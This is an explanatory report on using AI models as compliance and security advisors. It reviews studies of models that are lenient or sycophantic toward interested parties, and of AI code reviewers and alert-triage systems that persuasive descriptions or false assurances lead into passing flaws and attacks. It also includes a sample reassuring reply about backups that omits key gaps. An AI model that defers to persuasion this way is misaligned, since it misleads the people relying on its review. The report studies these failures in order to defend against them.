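As a remedy, Kim and colleagues have GPT-5 turn each article of a law into computer code with a checklist of questions. A second model answers the questions for each case, including who had to act, what they had to do, and when. The code then determines the verdict from the answers. The researchers tested this method on 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge the cases. They compared it with simpler methods, including one that describes each case as a flow of information.

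| How Qwen2.5-7B judged the cases | Violations found | Share of flags that were right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 88% | about 18% | 29% |
| Information-flow method | 28% | about 37% | 32% |
| Checklist and code | 80% | about 42% | 55% |

The share of correct flags is calculated from the other two columns. When asked directly, the small model found most of the violations, but only by flagging far too much. The checklist made its flags more reliable but raised the share of missed violations from about 12% to 20%. The information-flow method missed 72% but had a slightly better F1 score than the direct question, so a compliance team choosing between those two by F1 would pick the one that misses far more violations. All three might do worse on a company's raw files, because GPT-5 had condensed each finished decision into a short summary, which probably made the decisive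 facts easier to find.

The checklist allows three answers: yes, no, and no evidence. The system doesn't count "no evidence" as a violation, because in a legal case someone has to prove one. This makes sense for a regulator deciding whether to punish. But a customer who wants to know whether a supplier encrypts its backups should ask about any gap in the file, and a system that counted the gap as a pass would mislead them. The system does list the unanswered questions, but it can't distinguish absent evidence from evidence the model failed to find.

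### Ten models and six legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter et al., 2026) tested how closely models agree with people who have legal training. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt resembled what a company would submit to show that it complies with one article of the AI Act, but the researchers steered two-thirds of them towards a violation. Three of a pool of six experts, who were law students, law graduates or lawyers, scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). The researchers then compared each model's score with the median expert score.

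Agreement was good, with Gemini 2.5 Pro within one point of the experts on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The table shows the three most lenient models and two of the stricter ones. A rank correlation of 1 means a model put the excerpts in the same order as the experts.

| | Average difference from the experts' score | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | +0.74 | 0.80 |
| Grok 3 mini | +0.49 | 0.81 |
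| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.23 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5 did but scored them about half a point higher, so its problem was mostly leniency rather than an inability to tell good documents from bad ones. o3 mini scored 65 excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 lower. The prompts already included wording meant to prevent sycophancy. Asking for harsh scores made GPT-4o less lenient, but it then agreed less well with the experts in other ways.

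The experts also disagreed with one another. One tended to score 0.92 points too low and another 0.60 points too high. The gap between them was twice as large as o3 mini's leniency. One credit-scoring excerpt received a 1 and two 5s. A company that could choose its own reviewer might gain more from the most lenient expert than from the most lenient model.

An average difference doesn't show how many violations a model would pass. If a model raises a score from 1 to 2, the document still fails, but if it raises a score from 2 to 4, the document would probably pass. None of the ten models is newer than 2025, and nobody in the test was hoping for a particular score.

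### When the rule changes and the verdict doesn't

A model can reach the right verdict without using the rule it was given. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested for this by changing the rule while keeping the case the same. In each of almost 4,000 cases from 20 areas of regulation and company policy, they deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another area, or reversed its obligations so that "must" became "must not".

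Four general-purpose models changed their verdicts in only 7 to 9% of these trials, although they had judged 90 to 92% of the original cases correctly. This result is less damning than it seems because most of the cases were easy. Deleting the rule lowered accuracy by less than four points, since the description usually made the answer clear. For example, someone who has never read a privacy law would still suspect that a clinic shouldn't sell its patients' records without asking them.

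Each of the four models also judged between 94 and 187 cases correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. In those cases, an unrelated rule changed at least 73% of the verdicts, so the models evidently could use a rule when a case required one.

The low overall figure may also be due to the standard prompt, which cut off each rule after 300 characters, so a model may sometimes not have seen the part that mattered. The result also depends on the type of case. When Sadhu and colleagues tested the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on contract excerpts, changing the clause in question changed 32% of its verdicts. They did not test any leading commercial models.

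An unchanged verdict can be either a false pass or a correct fail. The risk of a false pass is greatest for an organisation whose rule is stricter than usual. Suppose a company's contracts require it to report a breach within 24 hours, and it reports one after 60. A model that relies on typical breach rules may pass this because many of them allow 72 hours. Asking models to quote the relevant clause first didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of them, and it made one slightly less accurate.

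The fifth model, Llama Guard 3, answered "compliant" in 98.5% of cases with the real rule and 99.6% with an altered one. About half of the cases were violations, so it caught at most about 3% of them. Llama Guard is a safety classifier that sorts text into 14 categories of harmful content, and the researchers had put the regulations into a slot meant for those categories. Its failure is not evidence against models designed for compliance work, but it is a good reason to test any classifier before using it for a new task, because a model that passes everything looks accurate where problems are rare.

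### Taking the salesperson's word

In the cases so far, someone neutral had prepared the description, or it at least included the violation. In real compliance work, the facts often come from a person who wants a particular answer.

In *Persuaded, Not Informed*, Balakavi (2026) used 100 simulated sales calls in which a model had to decide whether a potential customer met the company's criteria. Two of the criteria were whether the order fitted the customer's budget and whether the company could install the product in time. In 31 calls, the sales representative said that the order met one of these criteria when the company's price list or installation policy showed that it didn't. In one of these calls, the order was $1,400 over budget and needed three days to install, but the representative promised that it fitted the budget and would take a day.

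Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, cleared between 27 and 30 of the 31 deals. They had only the transcript of the call in this test, so they were not choosing the representative's word over the company's records. They still shouldn't have cleared the deals, since a careful reviewer would have said someone needed to check the price. However, the scoring gave no credit for that answer, because it accepted only the exact list of criteria the deal failed.

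Balakavi argues that the representative's claims misled the models and that a lack of information wasn't the cause, but the study's design can't separate the two explanations. Only 3 of the 35 deals that failed on budget or time involved no claim, which is too few to show what the models would have done without one.

Giving the models the records introduced new errors. GPT-4o mini found more of the real failures but also reported so many false ones that its share of fully correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. GPT-4o correctly cleared 15 of 20 sound deals from the transcript alone, but only 6 when it also had the records.

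Newer models handled the records better when they answered a separate question about each criterion. Claude Sonnet 5 had cleared 30 of the 31 bad deals on the representative's word, but with separate questions it caught 16 of 19 budget failures and cleared 17 of 18 sound deals. Balakavi recommends having the model extract only the quantities and limits, and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code. That method caught 81 to 90% of the 31 bad deals. His employer sells software that works this way. For Claude Sonnet 5, using code was only about four points more accurate than relying on the model's own answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

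### A client's side of the story

A model that can ask questions may find out what a person's account leaves out. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 26 models interviewed simulated clients and wrote legal memos, using 461 cases based on Chinese and American court opinions. Each client knew only their own version of events. A panel of other models compared each memo with the court's findings, and legal experts agreed with about 95% of the 422 panel decisions they checked.

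The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the relevant facts but handled only 58% of them correctly in light of the court's findings. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts, and the interview supported every claim in its memo, but it handled only 10% of the facts correctly. Like the client, it treated the dispute as one about unpaid wages, without first testing whether a contract or company policy entitled the client to the bonus. A supervisor who checked the memo against the interview would have found nothing wrong, because the client had supplied the evidence.

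Some clients gave short, evasive answers. In a case about an online report with a photo, Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps in the client's favour, assuming that the report was made up and that people could recognise the person in the photo. Across the study, models did worse with reluctant or deferential clients than with cooperative ones, while arguing with the models made much less difference. A manager who wants a favourable compliance report may therefore do better to say little than to object.

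Zhang and colleagues use the term "legal sycophancy" for a model's tendency to adopt the client's view. Their main sign is that a model covers many facts but corrects few of the client's mistakes. A model that was weak at law could produce the same pattern, and the study didn't test the same story told by a neutral person. The client's view also isn't always reassuring. The client in the pay dispute wanted to hear that the employer had done something wrong, and a model that adopted the employer's view would have said the employer had done nothing wrong.

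### False claims that the records contradict

In the sales calls and the legal interviews, the model had no access to the evidence against the account it was given. When a model has that evidence, a false claim can make it more careful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026), using AI agents that look up records and then act on them.

In one task, a user asked for an employee's account to be deactivated and sometimes added that she wasn't assigned to any project, although her record showed one. Across 16 tasks of this kind, 27 agents went ahead in 67% of trials without the remark and 28% with it. When the remark was true, including it raised the rate from 83% to 95%. So the agents were treating the remark as something to check against the record, not just becoming more cautious when they saw it.

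The 67% isn't an error rate, though, because an agent has no clear reason to think that one project should stop it unless the user mentions projects. The remark reassures the agent, but it also reveals a condition that matters to the user, which may explain much of its effect.

A different remark had the opposite effect. Users asked an agent to cancel a flight reservation under a certain name, and some added that there was only one. The search results showed one reservation but gave the number of matches as two. Among 18 agents that usually acted when there was only one match, the false remark raised the share of trials in which they acted from 65% to 78%. Across all 31 agents tested, the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check a user's claims about the record they are about to change, but tend to believe claims about records they haven't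 seen.

The newest models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 astra, always opened the second reservation when the search reported two, and never cancelled without asking. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they cancelled without asking in 93 to 100% of trials.

A current model would therefore probably notice the error if a compliance officer said that all staff had finished their training but the training record showed three who hadn't. It would be much less likely to question a claim that no other supplier has access to the data, unless something in the file suggested that one did. The code experiments are consistent with this, because the model had to work out that a check was missing, which is harder than reading a number next to a name.

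### Who pays for a security certificate

A customer who reads a supplier's SOC 2 report is much like the models that were given only the sales call. The supplier arranges and pays for the report, and the customer relies on it. Factories in Gujarat had a similar arrangement with their auditors before the reform changed who paid. A vendor that helps companies get certified also has a reason to make passing quick and easy, because its clients want to pass.

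The allegations against Delve show how little a reader can learn from a finished report. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the anonymous accuser compared allegedly leaked SOC 2 reports and wrote that they all used exactly the same language to describe how well a certain security procedure worked. Delve replied on 20 March 2026 that most modern compliance platforms offer a fixed set of controls, so some overlap is expected. It said that its templates were "starting points only" and that customers had to review, change and finalise their own materials.

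Identical wording fits either account. Many small software companies use the same controls, and auditors have stock phrases for a test that found no problem. The wording would be damning if nobody had carried out the test it describes, but a reader can't tell from the text whether anyone did.

The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the startup investor Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Neither the accusation nor the removal is a finding by a court or regulator. The Tech also pointed out that some of Delve's clients process Americans' health data and might wrongly believe they were following federal law if their compliance reports were fraudulent.

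Delve's reply also matters to anyone who uses a language model to review suppliers. If customers finalise their own materials, much of the evidence comes from the company that wants the certificate, and the reader depends on the auditor to have tested it. A model that sees only the finished report can check whether the listed controls meet the standard, but it would need the access records to find out whether anyone removed the accounts of staff who left last month.

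People also have to check what the model tells them. Compliance teams that don't check AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine as teams that do, according to *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026). But the unchecked outputs may not have caused the fines, because a team that skips this check may well skip others.

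## How can an advisor be built to raise the right amount of alarm?

Controlling what an advisor reads, what it must check and which cases it may close works better than telling it to be careful. In experiments, AI reviewers missed fewer problems when they didn't see a persuasive description of the work, or when a separate step checked each reassuring claim. In a simulated security centre, fixed rules sent most detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's assessment. General instructions helped less, and asking one model for harsher scores made it less accurate.

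Each remedy has a price, usually lost context, extra false alarms or more work, and none covers every kind of wrong all-clear.

### Hiding the interested party's account

A model can't defer to a claim that isn't in its input. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this with 33 known security flaws from 20 software projects. They put each flaw back into an isolated copy of the code and asked an AI review tool whether to accept the change. When the change came with a description written to persuade the reviewer, the tools accepted 32 of the 33.

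The researchers then removed text from those 32 changes and asked the tools again. The tools rejected 16 when the main description was removed, and 12 more when the shorter summary and code comments were removed too. The last four had passed even with no persuasive text, three of them because of a fault in one tool. Removing the text therefore restored detection in all 28 cases where the text had changed the result.

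Removing only the most obvious text may not be enough. Claude Code rejected 12 of 17 changes once the description was gone, but the other tool, CodeRabbit, rejected only 4 of 15.

A reviewer who doesn't see the description of a change also loses information. The description explains what the change is for, which the code alone may not show, and it can expose a bad change. One change passed with no real description but failed with one that claimed to improve security, because the reviewer noticed that the code did the opposite. All the changes in the experiment were harmful, so it doesn't show how many sound changes a reviewer would wrongly reject without a description.

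Hiding neutral context makes a model's judgments worse. When Canale withheld the tables that link people to their accounts and machines, the share of attacks that Gemini 3.1 flash-lite passed on to analysts fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not decrease. When Marino and colleagues withheld the text of the AI Act from GPT-4o, it scored more leniently and agreed less with the experts. A sensible rule is to keep records and regulations and remove opinions about the verdict. For the unsold coats, the model would get the sales figures and the accounting standard, but not the finance chief's $1 million figure.

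This rule is harder to apply when an interested party's statement is also evidence. A security team that says a large transfer at 2 a.m. is the nightly backup may well be right, and the model needs that information. When Liu and Gao removed all of a code-analysis tool's assurances, detection didn't improve where the assurances were false, and it fell by 10 points where they were true.

A compromise is to ask for a first verdict without the statement and a second one with it. Liu and Gao tested a version of this. It made true notes slightly more useful but raised detection under false assurances by only 5 points, possibly because the model could drop a correct warning on the second pass. A stricter version would let the second pass add warnings but require evidence before removing one. Changing the order of the documents is not a substitute. When So and Imas moved the memo about the chief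 executive's bonus from first place to second, it influenced the models' advice just as much.

### Checking each assurance in a separate step

The advisor has to deal with what the interested party says. Liu and Gao compared several ways to stop a model from accepting a false assurance, such as a note wrongly saying that a function already checks its input. Some were instructions within the review, and the best of these presented each assurance as a claim to verify.

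Another method added a step before the review. In a separate call, the model checked each of the tool's claims against the code and quoted the line that supported or contradicted it. The reviewing model then received the supported claims and a list of the contradicted ones.

| Method and data | Flaws found before | Flaws found after | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to verify, first set (deepseek-chat) | 64% | 82% | 16 / 1 |
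| Instruction to verify, new code (deepseek-chat) | 38% | 45% | 10 / 5 |
| Separate check, development set (deepseek-chat) | 59% | 72% | 18 / 5 |
| Separate check, new code (deepseek-chat) | 54% | 66% | 23 / 6 |
| Separate check, new code (qwen-plus) | 78% | 84% | 15 / 7 |

All the figures are for flawed functions with false assurances. The instruction at first showed a larger gain than the separate check, at 18 points, but this was probably partly luck, because Liu and Gao had picked it as the best of four on the same functions they used to measure it. On new code the gain was 7 or 8 points and could have been chance. For the separate check, they changed their procedure, choosing the method on one set of functions and testing it once on another. With deepseek-chat, the gain was 13 points on the first set and 12 on the second.

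The gain for qwen-plus was only 6 points and was not statistically significant. With true notes, it found 5 points fewer of the flaws, which could also be chance. Deepseek-chat still missed a third of the flaws after the check. Its detection rate rose by 12 points, although false assurances had lowered it by only 6 points on that code. The list of contradicted claims may have done more than reverse the effect of the false assurances, perhaps by making the model more likely to report flaws anywhere in the function.

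Telling the reviewer about a contradiction seems to matter. When Liu and Gao silently removed the refuted claims instead of listing them, the gain on the development set was only 6 points. When they printed the relevant line of code next to each note, with no separate check, the model did no better, even though the line contradicted the note.

The check doubles the number of calls to the model, but these are cheap next to staff time. Canale paid about $2 for all of Gemini 4's calls over two simulated days of alerts. A larger worry is that deepseek-chat also rejected 45% of the tool's true warnings when asked to verify them. A team could avoid this by sending only the assurances to the check, but Liu and Gao didn't test that version.

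Liu and Gao's separate check differed from asking a model to think again because it gave the model a specific claim and something to compare it with. In the alert-triage experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, general self-review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected.

Okumura had more success with a general follow-up, which restored most of the cautions that models had left out of their business advice. He suggests that companies use one AI agent to write a proposal and another to examine its causal claims. But in all six of his scenarios, the evidence was too weak to show cause and effect, so a model that added the same caution to everything would have scored perfectly. A fair test would also include proposals backed by good evidence.

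### Harsher instructions and more specific ones

The obvious remedy for a lenient model is to ask it to be tougher. Marino and colleagues' standard prompt told GPT-4o to be "rigorous but fair", and a second version asked for critical scores that were "harsh but fair".

| GPT-4o's scores compared with the experts' | Standard prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average leniency, in points | 0.46 | 0.13 |
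| Average size of error, in points | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Agreement (1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Average leniency can fall while accuracy gets worse, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out in the average. Suppose a model scores five documents correctly and five a point too high. Its average leniency and the average size of its errors are both 0.5 points. A harsh prompt then makes it take a point off five documents, two that were scored too high and three that were scored correctly. Three scores are still a point too high, and three are now a point too low. Average leniency has fallen to zero, but the average size of the errors has risen to 0.6 points.

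Something like this probably happened to GPT-4o. Under the standard prompt, its scores matched the experts' exactly on just over half of the documents, so lowering any of those scores made it wrong. The drop in rank correlation suggests that the harsh prompt changed some scores more than others.

GPT-4o ranked the documents about as well as GPT-5 did, so a compliance team could keep GPT-4o's scores and raise the pass mark to flag more documents. The team could use documents with known verdicts to choose the mark. It could also tell the model how serious each kind of error is, which helped in the emergency-care study.

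Specific instructions also did better in So and Imas's study of advice to a chief executive with a bonus at stake. When the forecast fell short of the bonus target, four models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting spending by 9.7 more points out of 100 than when the target was safe. The difference was 1.9 points when an instruction named the $250,000 bonus as a conflict that must not influence the recommendation.

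A general instruction to identify any conflicts of interest before making a recommendation reduced the difference by only about a quarter, and the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or a slight increase in the difference. Asking the models to consider all stakeholders barely helped.

A likely reason is that the models didn't identify the bonus as a conflict. Some openly gave it as a business reason for the cut. A model told to look for conflicts has to identify the bonus as one before it can set it aside, whereas the specific instruction already identifies it.

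So and Imas collected the comparison data in April and the later results in July, so changes to the models could account for some of the difference. The specific instruction also didn't remove the effect completely. The main practical difficulty is that somebody has to know about the bonus and want the advisor to ignore it. A finance chief who sets up their own assistant has little reason to write that instruction, so a body such as the board's audit committee should write it.

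### Limits on what a model may close

Instructions try to change a model's judgement. A company can also limit how much depends on that judgement. Canale did this in a simulated security centre with three rules:

1. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts.
2. So does any alert to which the detection software gives a risk score of 0.9 or more.
3. The model may close one of the remaining alerts only if it calls the alert benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

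Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 attacks. The first two rules sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's output. That left Gemini 4 only 25 to decide, and it missed none of them, though it did less well in later periods. It also cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

Canale had also improved the software that links related alerts, so the rules don't explain all of the gain. In one simulated period, 37% of the attacks reached analysts when Gemini 4 worked with the older software, and 67% when it worked with the new software. False alarms were the same. Better evidence therefore seems to have helped more than tighter limits.

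Without the limits on risk and confidence, the model would have dismissed four more attacks. The limits also added 2.5 false alarms a day, or about 11 in total. That is a good trade-off, but the simulation had nearly 50 attacks a day in a company of 200 people. At a real company, where attacks are rare, the same limits would produce far more false alarms for each attack they kept the model from dismissing.

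The third rule is the weakest because it relies on the confidence the model states. Canale also tried small models trained on examples in which the stated confidence was always 0.9. These models output 0.9 for every answer, so the rule never stopped them, and one dismissed 15 of the 25 attacks. Canale suggested calculating confidence from the model's past accuracy instead, but did not test this.

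Limits on what a model can close also reduce the damage from persuasion. In another test, an attacker could try up to eight innocent-sounding explanations for suspicious activity. This made flash-lite close 56% of the cases it would otherwise have kept open, or 30% with the limits. With up to four attempts, Gemini 4 closed 17% without the limits and 8% with them. A user with an innocent explanation and a stake in the answer might have a similar effect on the model, and the limits should help there too.

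Limiting when alerts can be closed does not help catch an attack that never raises one. The complete system caught 88% of the types of attack its detection rules had been written for, but only 17% of other types. A team that reports only how well its model handles alerts would not notice this gap.

Giving the model more authority saves time. When it could act on its own verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 9 minutes, with 6 human reviews a day. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 29 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. An overworked team will be tempted to let the model act on its own, so the decision to loosen its limits should belong to someone who isn't judged by the length of the review queue.

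### A named person for each warning

Someone still has to deal with an alert that stays open. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than a single agent. One cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which agents in a team checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group discussion and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

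Two changes to the team restored the safer behaviour of a single agent: naming an agent as safety lead, and having a coordinator publish a shared safety specification. The study tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently. It also concerns teams of AI agents and doesn't show that a human will act on a warning.

Ownership may matter to people too. Auditors who had built a fraud test were about twice as likely to pursue its warning as those who had inherited it. When a warning goes to a shared mailbox, nobody in particular is responsible for it. It would be better to send a suspected breach to the head of legal within an hour, with a named deputy for holidays.

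The advisor should also raise concerns with someone independent of the person applying the pressure. In Wang's audit experiment, models could escalate a matter to a more senior member of the firm. But if the pressure comes from the partner in charge of the audit, no one on the team is more senior. The advisor then needs a contact outside that partner's chain of command, such as the firm's head of audit quality.

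If the advisor escalated too often, the contact would soon start to skim the escalations. The firm could record which ones turned out to matter and use that record to adjust the rule.

### Nothing found and nothing wrong

An advisor that finds no problem should say what it examined, because the value of a search depends on how likely it was to find the problem. Let p be the probability of a problem before the search, and s the probability that the search would find it. If the search raises no false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining probability is

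p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a break-in has occurred. If a search that would find 90% of break-ins finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. In the Medlab case, the security firm monitored 3 of at least 127 computers. If the traces were on a single computer, picked at random from the full set, the firm had about a 2% chance of seeing them. Finding nothing would then lower the 30% chance only to about 29.5%. A report on either search could truthfully state that it had found no sign of a break-in.

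When their searches came back empty, the alert-triage agents concluded that nothing was wrong. Users may make the same mistake, since people in sycophancy research often took a neutral answer for approval. When a review doesn't support an all-clear, saying so is therefore safer than listing the findings and leaving the reader to notice what is missing.

An advisor needs to state severity and confidence separately, because "medium risk" could describe either a 2% chance of losing every customer record or a 60% chance of a wrongly dated form. These call for different responses, and a reader hoping for good news can choose the milder interpretation.

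An advisor should also base its stated confidence on something better than the model's own estimate. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such estimates as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The stated confidences of the Gemini models Canale tested scored 0.25 and 0.18. A record of past results would be more informative, for example that 6 of the last 200 similar all-clears were wrong.

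A long explanation does not always improve a warning. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, and other research in which explanations reduced over-reliance by making the answer easy to check. A warning that points to one line in a log is probably more useful than one that comes with a page of reasoning.

The evidence for these wording rules is mostly indirect. It shows how models and people misread incomplete results, but does not compare different ways of wording an all-clear. An organisation could test this itself by giving staff the same incomplete review in two wordings and recording how many go on to check the rest with each wording.

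### Deciding before seeing the answer

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for procedures that make people think before they accept advice. In one version, users write down their own decision before they see the AI's. Liu and Gao cite Buçinca and colleagues' finding that such procedures reduce over-reliance on AI.

Working out their own answer first should help auditors who would otherwise accept whatever the screen shows. It may do less for those who already want an all-clear, because their own first answer will lean that way too. Among the Big Four auditors, for instance, this step made no significant difference. Writing down "the backups are fine" could make a later warning harder to accept, since people tend to follow advice that matches what they already think.

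The advisor should not receive the user's decision before it gives its own. In the debugging experiment, the sycophantic chatbot had access to the students' mistaken ideas, and the students who used it barely improved. A form that collects the user's view and passes it straight to the model would make the user think first, as cognitive forcing intends, but would also encourage the model to agree.

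A better form might ask the user what evidence would change their mind. An IT manager who writes "a failed restore" before the review will find it harder to dismiss one afterwards. This is a plausible extension of the research on having users decide first, but those results don't establish that it works.

### A reassuring answer about backups, rewritten

Suppose an IT manager has to state on an insurance form whether the company has complete and tested backups. Answering yes keeps the premium down. The manager gives an AI assistant November's backup report and the company's equipment list, mentions that the backups have never caused any trouble, and asks it to confirm that everything is fine.

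The report shows 30 nightly jobs, all completed. The payroll server is on the equipment list but not in the report. Neither document mentions a restore test, in which someone copies the data back and checks that it works. A soothing answer might be:

> Your backups look healthy! All 30 nightly jobs in November completed without errors. Restore tests are good practice, so you may want to schedule one at some point, but you can confidently answer yes on the form.

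The figures are correct, but the answer leaves out the payroll server and describes the missing test as a minor improvement. An answer could also overstate the danger, perhaps with a warning that the company could lose everything and should stop work until it has rebuilt its backups.

The cost rule helps to choose between them. Say a restore test of the billing database costs $1,000 in staff time. A faulty backup would cost $20,000 on average over the next year, allowing for the good chance that the company never needs it. The test is worth doing if the chance of a fault is above 1,000 / 21,000, or about 5%. With no restore on record, it would be hard to argue that the chance is lower. Stopping billing for a weekend to rebuild the backups might cost $50,000, which would require a chance above 50,000 / 70,000, or about 71%. Nothing in the documents suggests that. (All of these figures are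 invented.)

An answer with the right amount of alarm would be:

> I wouldn't answer yes on the form yet, because these documents don't show that every system has a backup or that the backups work. The payroll server is on the equipment list but not in the backup report. If it has no backup, a disk failure could destroy the payroll records. The list may be out of date, or another service may copy that server, so I'd ask the payroll manager today. For the systems in the report, every nightly job finished in November, which shows that the software ran but not that you could get the data back. The documents include no restore test, so I'd restore the billing database to a spare machine before you send the form. I reviewed only one month's report and the equipment list, so I didn't check where you keep the copies or whether an intruder could delete them. I see no sign that you have lost any data,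 and no reason to interrupt billing. If the form is due before you can run the test, I'd answer "not tested" and send this review to the finance chief, who has to sign the form.

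## How can one test whether an advisor's alarm depends on what the user hopes to hear?

A tester can give the advisor the same evidence several times, changing only what the user stands to gain, and count how often the verdict changes. An advisor that gives one IT manager a sensible answer about backups may give a softer one to a manager who mentions a bonus, and nobody could tell from either answer alone. The test needs cases with known answers, both sound and flawed, because otherwise an advisor could pass by flagging everything.

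### Cases and messages

Suppose a company wants an AI model to review changes to its firewall, which controls what can connect to its network. The tester starts by collecting old changes whose outcomes the company knows. Pairs work best, such as a change that exposed a database and the corrected version that replaced it. The two versions are nearly identical, so the model can't score well by recognising a careless author or a risky project. The company's own records are better than public ones, which the model may have seen in training.

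The tester then writes several versions of the request.

| Version | What the user adds |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing |
| Hopes for a pass | "My team gets a bonus if this change passes." |
| Hopes for a fail | "I get the budget for a new firewall if this change fails." |
| Placebo interest | "My team gets a bonus if we finish the office move this month." |
| Confirmation only | After a neutral first verdict: "Please confirm your verdict or revise it." |
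| Unsupported challenge | After a neutral first verdict: "I was hoping for the opposite. Please reconsider." |

The added sentence should contain no evidence about the firewall. "I'm sure this one is fine" is unsuitable because a competent engineer's opinion is evidence, and a model may reasonably give it some weight. Stated beliefs should be tested separately. Each added sentence also needs at least two wordings, in case the model reacts to a particular phrase.

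The test includes a placebo because a model may change its verdicts whenever someone mentions money or consequences, regardless of what the user wants. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, changing one sentence about the consequences of the grade. The graders became more lenient, even when the consequence was a reward. As a placebo, So and Imas included a purchase that could not affect the chief executive's bonus.

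The confirmation request is also a control, because some verdicts change whenever anyone asks a model to look again. The tester sends the confirmation request and the challenge to separate copies of the same conversation, as Wang did with audit estimates, so both start from the same verdict. If more verdicts change after the challenge than after the confirmation request, the additional changes are a response to the user's disappointment.

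A model may also answer the same request differently each time. When Shahriar and colleagues ran part of their code experiment three times, the results had an average standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, so a single run can't establish a shift of two or three points. Five runs per case would be a reasonable start. The tester should count the majority verdict from those runs as one result, because repeating a question about one firewall change doesn't provide evidence about other changes.

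A model can answer consistently and still give way under pressure. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that models grading other models' work gave highly stable judgements when asked again neutrally, but reversed some of them when challenged. The models' stated confidence did not show which judgements were vulnerable.

The tester should try wordings on one set of cases, settle the messages and the analysis, and then run the final test once on a different set. Otherwise a wording may look good by luck, as probably happened with the best of Liu and Gao's instructions for checking false assurances.

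### A worked example

Say the company collects 100 flawed changes and 100 sound ones and gets these invented results:

| | Neutral | Hopes for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes flagged | 90 | 78 |
| Sound changes flagged | 12 | 5 |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 89% | 86.5% |

When the user hopes for a pass, the advisor withdraws 14 of its correct flags and adds 2 new ones. To check whether this could be chance, look only at the 16 flawed changes whose verdict differs. If the user's hopes made no difference, each of these would be as likely to gain a flag as to lose one, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2, in either direction, is

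2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.004.

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 16 tosses can give zero, one or two heads. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. It gives strong evidence that recall fell, but the size of the fall is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 to 19.5 points.

A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see a drop of 2.5 points and overlook more than half of the damage, because the advisor misses 12 more flaws but raises 7 fewer false alarms.

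Part of the 12-point fall may come from adding any remark, even an irrelevant one. If the placebo remark about the office move lowers the number of flagged flaws from 90 to 88, the user's interest in the verdict explains about 10 of the 12 points.

### Less able or less willing?

The advisor flags fewer sound changes as well as fewer flawed ones, which suggests that it has become more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure this reluctance. In this theory, the advisor rates how suspicious each change looks and flags those above a threshold. Flawed changes get higher ratings on average, but some sound changes are rated higher than some flawed ones.

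Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. Both use standard deviations as the unit:

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −[z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(12%) is −1.175. With the neutral request, d′ is 1.282 + 1.175 = 2.46, and c is −0.05. When the user hopes for a pass, d′ is 2.42 and c is 0.44, so the advisor distinguishes flawed from sound changes about as well, but a change has to look more suspicious before the advisor flags it.

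Another advisor's recall might also fall to 78%, but with its false-positive rate doubling to 24%. Its d′ would drop to 1.48, while c would stay close to zero. It would miss as many flaws as the reluctant advisor, but because it had become worse at recognising them. Lowering its threshold until it caught 90% of flaws again would raise its false-positive rate to about 42%, compared with about 13% for the reluctant advisor.

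At the costs used earlier, with one flawed change in every hundred, the advisor's greater reluctance to raise an alarm would add about $250,000 in costs per 10,000 changes, compared with its advice to a neutral user. If missed flaws cost little enough, the higher threshold might save money, but it would still be a fault because the team's bonus has no bearing on whether the firewall is safe.

Instructions seem to change a model's willingness to flag more than its ability. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how well 13 models refused unsafe requests while answering safe ones. The average criterion was 0.30 when the instructions stressed refusing and 0.55 when they stressed answering, and all 13 models moved in that direction. Sensitivity changed less, and the direction varied between models. (The three leading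 commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual results are rough.)

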